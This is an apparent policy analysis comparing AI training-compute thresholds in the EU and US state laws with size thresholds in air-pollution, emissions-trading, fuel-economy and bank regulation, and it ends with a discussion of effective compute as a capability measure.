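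The 10- and 25-ton thresholds still apply in 2026, but plants can now leave the major category more easily. Under EPA's former "once in, always in" policy, a plant that was a major source when the standards took effect had to keep meeting them even if its emissions later fell. EPA dropped the policy in a January 2018 memo. The California Attorney General's *CCAT v. USEPA Cal AG Opening Brief* (2018) challenged the memo, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2019 because the memo was not a final decision. EPA put the change into a regulation in 2020. In 2024, it restored part of the old policy for plants that emit certain persistent toxic pollutants, but Congress overturned that rule in 2025.

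A plant that emits 2 tons a year because of strict controls can therefore accept a 9-ton limit, weaken its controls and emit more than before. SB 53 is stricter in this respect, because a company that has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP remains a frontier developer even if all its later models are smaller. However, those smaller models still need no transparency reports.

The public has some opportunity to check the limits that plants accept. According to ALL4's *Proposed Revisions to Minor New Source Review Public Participation Requirements*, EPA proposed on July 7, 2026, to revise the rules for public participation in construction permits for minor sources, including synthetic minor ones. EPA says the proposal does not change any emission standard. But a synthetic minor source's emissions depend on the limit in its permit, so it matters who can read the permit before the agency approves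 it. Outsiders would also have trouble checking compute limits, because developers rarely publish the necessary figures.

### Rules for many small sources

A stationary source that emits hazardous pollutants in amounts below the thresholds for a major source is an "area source". Dry cleaners, gas stations and small metal-plating shops are usually area sources. One of them does little harm, but a city may have hundreds, often close to people's homes. The Clean Air Act therefore requires EPA to regulate enough kinds of area source to cover 90% of their emissions of the 30 pollutants that most threaten public health in cities. EPA has set standards for about 70 kinds. It can base these standards on generally available technology rather than on what the best plants achieve.

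EPA's rule for gas stations sets some requirements for every station and adds more as monthly sales rise, though none are as detailed as the controls for a chemical plant. A station that sells less than 10,000 gallons a month mainly has to avoid spills and keep containers closed. Above that amount, it must fill its tanks through a pipe that reaches close to the bottom, which reduces vapor. Above 100,000 gallons, it also needs equipment that returns vapor to the delivery truck.

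The EU's two tiers for AI models follow a similar pattern, with lighter duties in the lower tier. The American state laws have no equivalent of area-source rules for developers that have never crossed 10^26. EPA's approach suggests that states could add a few light duties for smaller models, such as a short notice before release, without applying the whole law to them.

Copies of an open-weight model are more like cars than like area sources such as dry cleaners. They resemble area sources in that there are many of them in many places, and a regulator would hardly notice any one of them. But an inspector can visit the owner of a dry cleaner, while a rule that applies after a model's release may reach almost none of its copies. A rule that applies before release reaches all of them because they come from a single developer. Governments regulate cars this way, setting emission standards for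 manufacturers before sale rather than trying to redesign millions of engines afterward. However, a carmaker can recall defective cars, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Harm from models also adds up differently from pollution. Ten dry cleaners release roughly ten times as much solvent as one, but a single copy of a model may contribute to a catastrophe while thousands of others do no harm. A regulator therefore cannot set an allowable level of danger per copy the way EPA can divide allowable emissions among sources.

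### A threshold made for other pollutants

A threshold can fail badly when a law applies it to something its drafters did not have in mind. The Clean Air Act has two permit programs with thresholds of 100 or 250 tons a year. One requires a permit to operate a large plant, and the other requires a permit to build or modify one in an area with acceptable air quality. Potential emissions count, as in the hazardous-pollutant rules. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations' *40 CFR 52.21* (2020) classifies certain kinds of plant as major if they emit "or \[have\] the potential to emit" 100 tons a year.

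These numbers suit pollutants such as nitrogen oxides but not carbon dioxide. Under EPA's standard emission factors, a small gas boiler without pollution controls emits about 1,200 times as much carbon dioxide as nitrogen oxides. A boiler that emits 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year would be found in a large industrial plant, while one that emits 100 tons of carbon dioxide a year could heat an apartment building.

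This became a practical problem after the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the act. EPA set greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles, and concluded that the permit programs for factories and buildings now had to cover the same gases. The Supreme Court's *Util. Air Regulatory Grp. v. E.P.A* (2014) gives EPA's estimates of what would have happened at the original thresholds:

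| | Before | With greenhouse gases at the original thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit applications a year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly administrative cost of construction permits | $12 million | Over $1.5 billion |
| Sources that need operating permits | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Yearly administrative cost of operating permits | $62 million | $21 billion |

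To prevent this, EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* (2010) raised the thresholds for greenhouse gases. From July 2011, a source's greenhouse gases alone would trigger the permit requirement only if it could emit at least 100,000 tons a year of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that weights each gas by its warming effect. That was up to 1,000 times the threshold in the act. EPA called this a phase-in and promised to consider lower thresholds later.

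The Supreme Court rejected the rule in 2014. It held that the act's numbers were unambiguous, so EPA had no power to replace them with its own. The Court reasoned that if including greenhouse gases made the permit programs unworkable, EPA should have concluded that the permit triggers did not cover those gases.

But the Court let EPA regulate greenhouse gases at plants that already needed construction permits because of their other pollutants. The government told the Court that these plants produced about 83% of greenhouse-gas emissions from stationary sources, and that the additional plants covered by the Tailoring Rule produced only 3%. The older thresholds covered most of the large emitters because a plant that burns a lot of fuel usually releases large amounts of both greenhouse gases and other pollutants. A proxy can therefore work for a harm it doesn't measure, as long as the two are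 correlated. Training compute thresholds rely on the same kind of correlation between compute and capability, which is weakest for small models with efficient training or good teacher models.

The clearest warning for compute thresholds is against using one number for different kinds of models. If Biden's executive order had applied its lower threshold for biological models to all models, it would have covered even SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters. A fixed compute threshold also gradually covers fewer of the models with a given capability. This differs from EPA's problem, which was too much coverage from the first day.

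The ruling also shows why it matters who may change a threshold. The European Commission has express power to amend the EU threshold, so it doesn't have to reinterpret the text. The Supreme Court's ruling concerned a federal agency, but a state agency would face the same objection if it tried to enforce a threshold of 10^25 under a statute that sets it at 10^26.

Under the rules that followed the decision, greenhouse gases affect a construction permit only if a plant already needs one for another pollutant and exceeds 75,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Trinity Consultants' *EPA Recission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding is Final* (2026) warns that even this requirement may lapse. In February 2026, EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health and welfare, the basis of its vehicle standards. The withdrawal did not itself repeal any limits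 for stationary sources, according to Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*. EPA partially repealed the power-plant standards on September 14 and has proposed repealing the rest, according to its *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*. On November 3, Jones's *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests* (2026) reported that the courts had not yet resolved the challenges to EPA's actions.

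One argument in those cases, over whether to judge sources together or separately, bears directly on small models. In *Eliminating the Foundation*, an analysis from Harvard's environmental law program, Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) explain that EPA used to ask whether greenhouse gases from all sources together were dangerous and whether vehicles contributed to them. It now asks whether emissions from new American vehicles are dangerous on their own, and concludes that their effect is trivial. Kranz and colleagues think this conflicts with the 2007 decision in which the Supreme Court said that agencies may "whittle away" at large problems over time.

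A regulator that judged AI models only one by one could also dismiss nearly every small model, even if together they made attacks much more common. But the case for judging each source by its additional effect is stronger for models than for emissions. A ton of carbon dioxide adds to the total no matter how much others emit, whereas a new open-weight model adds little danger if attackers can already download an equally capable one. The first release at a given level of capability therefore deserves much more scrutiny than the tenth. Pollution law has little reason to distinguish between tons of gas in this way.

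### Adding up the units at one site

Plants in the EU Emissions Trading System must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the total supply of allowances falls over time. The system covers any site whose fuel-burning equipment has a total rated thermal input above 20 MW, with a few exceptions such as municipal waste incinerators. Rated thermal input is the maximum rate at which equipment can take in energy as fuel, so it measures capacity rather than actual use. A gas-fired site running at 20 MW all year would emit about 35,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

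An owner can't escape by installing several small boilers in place of one large one, because the EU's emissions trading directive adds them together:

Q = Σ qᵢ, for units with qᵢ ≥ 3 MW

Q is the site's total and qᵢ is the thermal input of each boiler, turbine, furnace or other unit that burns fuel. A site with boilers of 12, 7 and 2.5 MW counts as 19 MW and stays outside the system, although its equipment adds up to 21.5 MW. If the owner replaces the smallest boiler with a 4 MW one, Q becomes 23 MW and the site enters the system. Once a site is in the system, its permit also includes the units below 3 MW.

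AI thresholds apply to each model separately. Suppose a company trains five specialized models from scratch, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, and sells them as a single product that sends each task to the most suitable one. Training them took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but none of them exceeds the EU threshold. The European directive's approach would be to add them up. That would be harder than adding up boilers, because a factory has a physical boundary, while an AI product can call models from other companies and change from week to week. The total would also overstate the product's abilities, because five weaker models do not necessarily equal one strong model, whereas the emissions from five boilers do add up.

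The directive's treatment of small units is a better guide for models that pass from one company to another. Its 3 MW cutoff is 15% of the 20 MW threshold. A 15% cutoff under the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold would ignore contributions below 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. In the earlier example of two companies, this cutoff would count company B's 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which fell below the Commission's one-third test, and put the model above the threshold. It would still ignore something like DeepSeek's fine-tuning on R1's solutions, which took only about a thousandth as much compute as the cutoff. Unlike a small boiler, which cannot produce most of a site's emissions, a small training run can produce a large part of a model's ability.

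Executive Order 14110 included a closer American parallel to the EU's site rule. It required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, counting machines in one data center that were connected by fast networking. At full speed, such a cluster would take less than 12 days to reach 10^26 operations. Like the 20 MW threshold, the requirement was based on capacity and added up the equipment at one site. A developer could have avoided it by spreading a training run over several data centers.

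The 20 MW threshold still applies in 2026. Member states can exempt some small sites that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year if equivalent measures apply to them. The EU has chosen to cover much smaller sources, such as home boilers and cars, by regulating fuel suppliers in a separate trading system due to begin in 2028. Suppliers know how much fuel they sell, so regulators don't have to check each boiler and car.

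Heim and Koessler support a somewhat similar approach for AI, in which a high compute threshold identifies the largest cloud companies, which must then check who their customers are. This could help find training runs and large-scale misuse on rented chips. It would do little about compact models that people run at home, because they use their own gaming cards instead of renting computing power.

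### Standards that vary with a car's weight

Many fuel-economy standards depend on the size of the car. In the United States the target varies with a car's footprint, the area between its wheels, and in Japan it varies with weight. Larger or heavier cars get easier targets, so their makers don't have to match the fuel economy of a small car, but this also rewards manufacturers for making cars bigger.

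Japan's rules made this reward unusually easy to see. Under its targets for 2010, a gasoline car weighing 1,265 kg had to get 16.0 km per liter, while one weighing 1,266 kg had to get only 13.0. Economists call a jump like this a notch, because crossing a threshold slightly changes the requirement a lot.

Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used Japanese government data on cars sold between 2001 and 2013 to study how manufacturers responded. Without the notches, the number of models should have changed fairly smoothly with weight, so they fitted a smooth curve to the numbers at weights away from the notches and compared it with the actual numbers. Far more cars than expected weighed just enough to qualify for an easier target. They estimate that the policy made about 10% of Japanese cars heavier, by an average of 110 kg.

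During the period, Japan introduced a new schedule with more and narrower weight classes. The excess cars disappeared from the old notches and reappeared at the new ones, which is strong evidence that manufacturers were reacting to the rule and that the pile-ups did not come from another cause, such as a popular engine or body design. The added weight worked against the rule's purpose, since heavier cars burn more fuel, and made the cars more dangerous to other people on the road.

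Ito and Sallee also studied tax incentives that Japan introduced in 2009 for cars that beat the fuel economy target for their weight. A manufacturer could qualify by improving fuel economy, adding weight or doing both. Ito and Sallee followed models through redesigns to estimate what each change cost, then compared policies. Easier targets for heavy cars spread the cost of compliance more evenly, but a single target for all cars can also do this, without rewarding added weight, if manufacturers can trade credits.

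Japan has since moved to a smooth curve for its 2030 targets, so one additional kilogram no longer brings a large benefit, though a heavier car still gets an easier target. In the United States, EPA has ended greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles, but the separate federal fuel-economy standards remain and still depend on footprint. In 2025, Congress reduced the civil penalty for missing them to zero, so a manufacturer has little financial reason to comply.

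The EU and state compute thresholds do not vary with model size, and the Japanese evidence is a good reason to be cautious about changing that. Suppose a legislator wanted to catch overtrained compact models and set a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, but kept 10^25 for larger ones. Qwen3.8-27B, at an assumed 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would be above its threshold. If Alibaba trained a 30-billion-parameter version on the same data, it would take 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP but be exempt. The larger version would need only about 11% more memory and be slightly more capable. If the law counted total rather than active parameters, a developer could use a mixture-of-experts design to add parameters with even less extra compute.

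A uniform compute threshold also creates a notch, a point where obligations jump. A developer planning a 289-billion-parameter model with 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP could fall below the EU threshold by training on 3% fewer tokens. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the model's predicted loss would rise by only about 0.0005, too little for users to notice. Some banks similarly keep their assets just below regulatory thresholds. The EU's presumption is less rigid than Japan's old weight classes because a provider can rebut it and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. But staying below 10^25 FLOP is still much easier than either procedure.

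It is hard to tell whether developers deliberately keep training runs just below compute thresholds. Kaplan's statement that many of Anthropic's 2026 models took considerably less than 10^26 FLOP fits better with efficient training than with an effort to finish just below California's threshold. Ito and Sallee could test the effect properly because they had the weight of every car and the regulation's weight cutoffs changed. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 FLOP, a regulator could look for a similar shift in training runs, but only if developers also had to report the compute used for models below the threshold.

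## Bank rules: asset thresholds, systemic scores and what happens just below the line

Bank regulators can count the banks just below a threshold, because banks report their size whether or not the stricter rules apply. This makes banking one of the best-documented examples of using size as a proxy for danger. A bank's assets are mainly its loans and bonds, and its capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The failure of a large bank can bring down others, so regulators demand more capital and closer supervision as banks grow.

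### From $50 billion to $250 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Some observers thought the post-crisis rules had gone too far, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)*. The 2018 act of that name raised the threshold to $250 billion. The act also let the Federal Reserve apply the standards to companies with $100 billion or more in certain circumstances, according to the agency's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026).

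Economic growth explains little of this increase. The US economy grew by about 37% in current dollars between 2010 and 2018, so a threshold that kept pace would have reached just under $70 billion. Lawmakers raised the threshold further than that because they judged midsize banks to be less dangerous than Congress had assumed in 2010.

In 2019, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies sorted large banks into four categories, with the strictest rules in the first:

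| Category | Banks it covers |
|---|---|
| I | US banks whose failure could threaten the global financial system |
| II | Banks with at least $700 billion in assets or $75 billion in cross-border activity |
| III | Banks with at least $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure |
| IV | Other banks with at least $100 billion in assets |

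Short-term wholesale funding is money that a bank borrows for short periods, mostly from other institutions, which may stop lending in a panic. A bank with $150 billion in assets can therefore be placed in Category III because of one risky activity. A compute law could similarly put a model in a stricter tier if it exceeded either the compute threshold or a limit on something else. This design works only if the list of risks includes the right ones, which the bank rules' list did not in 2023.

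### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, with about $210 billion in assets. That was four times the 2010 threshold but below the 2018 one, and its parent company was in Category IV. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, its losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its entire capital, but accounting rules did not require it to deduct them from that capital. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, which none of the category tests measured. Customers withdrew about $42 billion in one day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next.

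Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own role. The review found that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage its risks, and that supervisors had underestimated its weaknesses and been too slow to make it fix the ones they found. It also found that the lighter rules adopted after the 2018 law and a shift in supervisory policy had made supervision less effective. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's conclusion that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would likely have made the bank more resilient.

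The review's estimates support that cautious wording. Under the earlier liquidity rule, the bank would have needed enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. It would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, so it would have had to act sooner. But the rule's 30-day scenario does not include customers trying to withdraw more than 80% of their deposits in two days. The earlier capital rules would also have made the bank deduct from its capital about $1.9 billion of losses on bonds it was willing to sell, but not the $15 billion of losses on its other bonds.

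Not everyone accepts that the 2018 law deserves much of the blame. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* presents that conclusion as the Federal Reserve's own view. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by the bank regulation blogger bankregblog, calls the review's most interesting conclusions also "the most nebulous", citing the one about supervisory policy. Critics can point out that supervisors already had the power to act. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. An earlier stress test might not have helped, because the Federal Reserve's main scenarios at the time assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis.

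On this evidence, the higher threshold weakened the bank's defenses but was not the main cause of its failure. The case also shows the risk of relying on discretionary powers, since the Federal Reserve could have applied stricter standards to banks of this size and chose not to. The European Commission's power to designate an AI model below 10^25 FLOP will likewise have no effect if nobody looks for such models or officials are reluctant to use it.

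The rules also took effect too slowly. The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, but the rules used a four-quarter average of its assets and then allowed it time to comply. Its first stress test was not due until 2024, three years after it crossed $100 billion. A delay that long would make a compute threshold ineffective, because the largest training runs grow so quickly.

### Banks that stop growing at the line

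A commentary on the 2018 law published by Mondaq suggests that some regional banks had deliberately limited their growth to avoid the stricter rules. Economists can use this behavior to estimate what the rules cost. If a bank would be most profitable with A dollars in assets but stays at the threshold T, it gives up some profit. It will do so only if the rules would cost it more. The largest bank that still stays small is therefore close to indifferent:

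π(A) − π(T) = R

Here π is the bank's profit at a given size and R is the cost of the rules. Nobody can observe the size a bank would have chosen without the rules, but the excess of banks below the threshold and the shortage just above it indicate how much banks have limited their size. Ito and Sallee's study of Japanese car weights uses similar reasoning.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) applied this method to the Dodd-Frank thresholds in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*. They estimate that the costs banks avoided were substantial, but significantly lower than the costs banks reported. The result depends on their model of how profit varies with size, but it is still a good reason to distrust companies' own estimates of compliance costs, including in the dispute over a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

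A cluster of training runs just below a compute threshold would be weak evidence that the law is burdensome. A developer can trim a 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP run to fit under the EU threshold with almost no loss of quality, so even trivial duties might persuade it to do so. Cutting a 3 × 10^25 FLOP run to fit would raise the predicted loss by about 0.017, more than 30 times the increase from the smaller cut. Developers would make cuts that large only if the duties were burdensome.

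### Scoring the most important banks

For the largest banks, regulators do not rely on size alone. The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors, scores them on five equally weighted categories:

- Size, measured by total exposures.
- Interconnectedness, meaning how much the bank owes to other financial institutions and they owe to it, plus the securities it has issued.
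- Substitutability, or how hard it would be for others to take over services such as processing payments and holding investors' assets.
- Complexity, including its derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets) and assets that are hard to value.
- Cross-border activity.

Every category except size has several indicators. For each one, the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks and multiplies by 10,000:

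indicator score = 10,000 × bank's amount / sample total

A bank with 3% of the total therefore scores 300. The indicators in a category are averaged, with less weight on two of the substitutability indicators, and the overall score is the average of the five categories. The Basel Committee gave this example, with invented figures, in an earlier version of its text:

| Category | Indicator scores | Category score |
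|---|---|---|
| Size | 250 | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | 300, 125, 200 | 208.3 |
| Substitutability | 500, 2,000, 10 | 836.7, reduced to 500 by a cap |
| Complexity | 375, 400, 400 | 391.7 |
| Cross-border activity | 75, 50 | 62.5 |
| Overall | | 282.5, rounded to 283 |

The current version adds an indicator for trading volume, but this bank would still reach the cap on substitutability, so its score would not change.

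A bank with a score of 130 or more is listed as globally systemic and must hold additional capital. The requirement starts at 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily. It rises by half a percentage point for every 100 points of score, to 2.5% for scores from 430 to 529, and then jumps to 3.5%. The bank in the example scores between 230 and 329, so it must hold an additional 1.5%.

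Supervisors can add a bank that scores below 130, but only in exceptional cases and with documented, verifiable evidence. They must consider how much damage the bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail. To guard against favoritism, the rules require stronger evidence from a bank's home supervisor when it argues for a lower requirement, and from foreign authorities when they argue for a higher one. Governments could adopt a similar rule if they ever judged AI models jointly, since each may want to protect its own companies.

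The scoring formula would be a poor fit for AI models. Substitutability is capped at 100 points, so a bank that dominated only the services this category measures could not reach the 130-point threshold without a supervisor's intervention. Similarly, an AI model that was exceptional at designing pathogens but had little training compute and few users could stay below a threshold based on an averaged score. Separate triggers, as in the American bank categories, would be safer because a low score on one measure could not cancel out a high score on another.

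Compute rules could more easily copy graded requirements, at least in part. Under current US rules, a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets needs another $5 billion in capital when it moves up one ordinary step. A March 2026 proposal would cut each step from 50 basis points to 10, according to Orrick (2026). The bank would then need only $1 billion more per step, so it would have less reason to stay just below a line. Capital is easy to divide into small amounts, whereas a developer either notifies the regulator or does not. But the depth of the developer's testing, the frequency of audits and its share of the regulator's costs could all rise gradually with compute.

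### Smaller on December 31

Banks calculate most of the indicators from their position on a single day, usually the end of the year. Suppose a bank has $500 billion in risk-weighted assets, an overall score of 233 and a derivatives score of 375. If it cuts its derivatives by 20% in late December, which it can reverse in January, its overall score falls by about 5 points, to 228. Its additional capital requirement then drops from 1.5% to 1% of risk-weighted assets, which frees $2.5 billion in capital.

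Banks reduce some of their activity at year-end to lower their systemic scores. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) attributes about half of the year-end fall in over-the-counter derivatives (contracts that banks arrange directly with each other or with clients) to the scoring system. This effect amounts to 3% to 5% of global activity a year. The underlying working paper, *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (2024), uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares how affected and less affected groups change over time. This helps separate the effect of the scores from other reasons banks adjust their accounts in December.

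Research on European banks, quoted by Investment Executive, also found that scores fell at year-end. In some years, a few banks seem to have avoided the list of systemic banks.

The Basel Committee proposed in March 2024 to base most indicators on averages over the year, but its 2025 assessment still used year-end data. The Federal Reserve's March 2026 proposal would require daily averages for items that banks can trade quickly, such as derivatives, and monthly averages for some others. On December 1, 2026, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the agency expected to finish the rule shortly.

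Averaging would not help with an ordinary compute threshold, because a developer cannot temporarily reduce the compute used to train a model. It could help with a threshold that moves with the largest run, where one exceptional model could exempt everyone else. Suppose the largest runs in three successive years take 4 × 10^25, 2 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, and the next takes 10^28. A threshold set at a tenth of the latest run would rise tenfold, and one set at a tenth of the three-year average would still rise ninefold, because the newest run is so much larger than the others. Using the three-year median would limit the rise to fivefold, which is the normal yearly growth in this example.

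### Fixed numbers in a growing economy

The United States calculates a second score for its systemic banks and applies whichever of the two gives the higher requirement. The second score multiplies most of a bank's dollar amounts by fixed numbers instead of dividing them by a global total, so that a bank can predict its score without knowing what its competitors will do. But this score also rises with inflation and economic growth. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined score of the eight American systemic banks rose by 18% using fixed numbers and fell by 3% using global totals.

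The Federal Reserve proposes to divide most of the fixed numbers by 1.2 and then adjust them each year for growth in nominal GDP. Together with the other changes, this would lower the average additional requirement from 2.7% to 2.3%, according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). Waller argues in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Christopher J. Waller* (2026) that only a bank's size relative to the economy matters. Bank of America held $6 billion in assets in 1930, more than any other bank in the world, but a bank of that size would count as a community bank today. Waller rejects indexing to consumer prices because banks also grow when the economy produces more.

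This argument does not transfer well to AI. A $6 billion bank became less important as the economy grew around it, but a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become harmless when larger models appear. Better defenses may reduce the danger, but not necessarily as fast as the largest training runs grow. An automatic adjustment to a compute threshold would therefore need to follow the compute required for a particular dangerous capability, which has been falling and is much harder to measure than GDP.

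The $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion thresholds still apply in December 2026, but they may soon rise. In June, Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve was reviewing its thresholds because small, low-risk banks cross them just by growing with the economy (*Statement by Michelle W. Bowman*, 2026). *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* (Walker, 2026) names Deutsche Bank's American arm and American Express among the biggest beneficiaries. Reuters reported in September that the Fed was drafting increases (Holloway, 2026, *Fed weighs raising bank oversight thresholds, Reuters reports*), and *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) confirmed the plan in October.

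Other efforts would make future adjustments automatic. In January, House Republicans proposed linking asset thresholds to GDP, Banking Dive reported. In September, *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026) described a Senate bill on indexing. The Federal Reserve is also preparing to update the fixed dollar amounts in its regulations every five years. Some of these amounts have not changed in four decades.

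One of the March proposals would tighten a rule that mattered at Silicon Valley Bank. Banks with $100 billion to $700 billion in assets would have to include in their capital most unrealized gains and losses on the bonds they are willing to sell.

### The leverage ratio as a backstop

Most capital requirements depend on how risky a bank's assets are supposed to be. The leverage ratio ignores risk and compares capital with everything the bank holds:

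risk-weighted ratio = K / Σ wᵢAᵢ

leverage ratio = K / Σ Aᵢ

K is the bank's capital, Aᵢ is the amount of each kind of asset and wᵢ is its risk weight. The full leverage ratio for large banks also counts some off-balance-sheet commitments.

Suppose a bank has $60 billion in government bonds with a risk weight of zero, $30 billion in mortgages with a weight of 50% and $10 billion in business loans with a weight of 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are $25 billion, so under a 10% requirement it needs $2.5 billion in capital. A loss of 2.5% on its total assets would wipe out that capital. A 4% leverage requirement applies to total assets regardless of their weights, so under that rule the bank needs $4 billion.

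Regulators use both risk-weighted capital requirements and a leverage ratio because each covers a weakness in the other. Risk weights can be wrong, and a bank that calculates its own has a reason to make them low. The leverage ratio is hard to manipulate in that way, but it requires as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan. If it were the only rule, banks would have a reason to replace safe assets with riskier ones that pay more. In November 2025, US regulators eased the additional leverage requirement for the largest banks so that it would more often serve as a backstop than as the tightest limit.

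Under a rule that regulators eased in April 2026, qualifying community banks may skip the risk-weighted calculation if they keep a leverage ratio of at least 8%, twice the basic minimum. An AI law could similarly let small developers choose between expensive tests and a simpler but stricter condition.

Training compute could serve as a backstop to tests of what a model can do. A developer may test a model badly or have a commercial reason to find it harmless, but a weak test would not lower the model's compute total. A threshold could require an outside check of every very large model, even if the developer's tests found no danger. The threshold would not help with compact models. The leverage ratio works for banks because it counts every dollar of assets, but a small model trained efficiently or with a good teacher model may have used little compute.

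Even a good backstop depends on complete inputs. Silicon Valley Bank reported a leverage ratio of about 8% because losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity did not reduce its measured capital. A model's compute total has the same kind of gap if it leaves out the compute used to train its teacher model.

### Lending outside the banks

Strict rules for banks can push business toward lenders that the rules do not cover. Banks made about 60% of American mortgages in 2008 and around 35% in 2023, according to Bowman, who wants to ease the capital rules on mortgages partly to bring that lending back. Nonbank lenders may also have won business by offering faster or more convenient service. Banks still carry some of the risk, because they have rapidly increased their lending to nonbank lenders.

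AI development could shift in a similar way. A company that stays below California's threshold can still build a capable model using another company's outputs or open weights. Banks have responded to doubts about nonbank lenders by tightening the terms of their loans to those lenders. The developer of a closed model could likewise check which customers are buying its outputs in bulk to train their own models.

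Bank supervisors also have more chances to correct a mistake than regulators of open-weight models do. Large American banks report detailed data on their systemic risk every quarter, so a supervisor who misjudges a bank can reassess it the next quarter. Regulators took control of Silicon Valley Bank on the Friday it failed and had guaranteed all its deposits by Sunday evening. A regulator that finds a dangerous capability in an open-weight model after its release can order the developer to stop distributing it, but can't shut down copies that people have already downloaded.

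## Triggers based on what a model can do

A law could measure a model's abilities directly instead of inferring them from training compute. The EU act already does this in principle, since its upper tier is for models that match the most advanced ones, and 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model belongs there. Developers and researchers have suggested supplementing or replacing a compute threshold with effective compute, pretraining loss, capability indices or tests for dangerous capabilities.

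Google's Gemma 3 27B and the original GPT-4 are useful for comparing these measures because Gemma is smaller and took far less compute to train, but scores slightly higher on benchmarks. Neither model is near the 2026 frontier. Google trained Gemma on 14 trillion tokens, or about 520 per parameter. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute, so those figures are outside estimates.

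| | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2025 | March 2023 |
| Parameters | 27 billion | About 1.8 trillion |
| Training compute | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Position under the EU's 10^25 threshold | Below | Above |
| Weights | Open | Closed |

### Effective compute

Effective compute is the number of operations a developer would need to build an equally capable model with a fixed set of reference methods. If methods become g times as efficient each year, a model trained with F operations t years after the reference date has an effective compute of:

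F_eff = F × g^t

With the methods of GPT-4's release date as the reference, Gemma 3 27B gets two years of improvement. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, each of its operations counts 36 times. The other published rates give very different totals:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gemma's effective compute | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.5 times |
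| 2.7-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.8 times |
| 6-fold | 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.9 times |
| 16-fold | 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 28 times |

Gemma ranks below GPT-4 at the two lower rates and well above it at the others. At the 2.1-fold rate, Gemma's compute in 2023 operations is almost exactly 10^25, so a threshold set at that level would cover the model at a rate of 2.10 but not at 2.09, and nobody can measure the rate that precisely.

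An average rate also fits individual models badly. Google trained Gemma 3 partly by distillation, which the sixfold rate leaves out, so Gemma's adjusted compute comes out too low. Ignoring overtraining makes it too high. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a compute-optimal model could match Gemma's predicted loss with 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so a careful regulator would divide Gemma's total by 2.6 before adjusting for better methods. The result is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP at the sixfold rate, still above GPT-4's total, but only 6.4 × 10^24 at the 2.7-fold rate, which is below the EU threshold.

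A regulator could instead measure how efficient each model actually is. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, C = k log F + b, capability C depends on compute F and on the contribution of the training recipe, b. If b₀ is the contribution of the reference recipe, then:

F_eff = e^((C − b₀)/k)

Effective compute calculated this way is a capability score in other units and does not depend on the model's actual compute. The developer has to test the finished model to get it. A figure calculated before training relies on a guess about the recipe.

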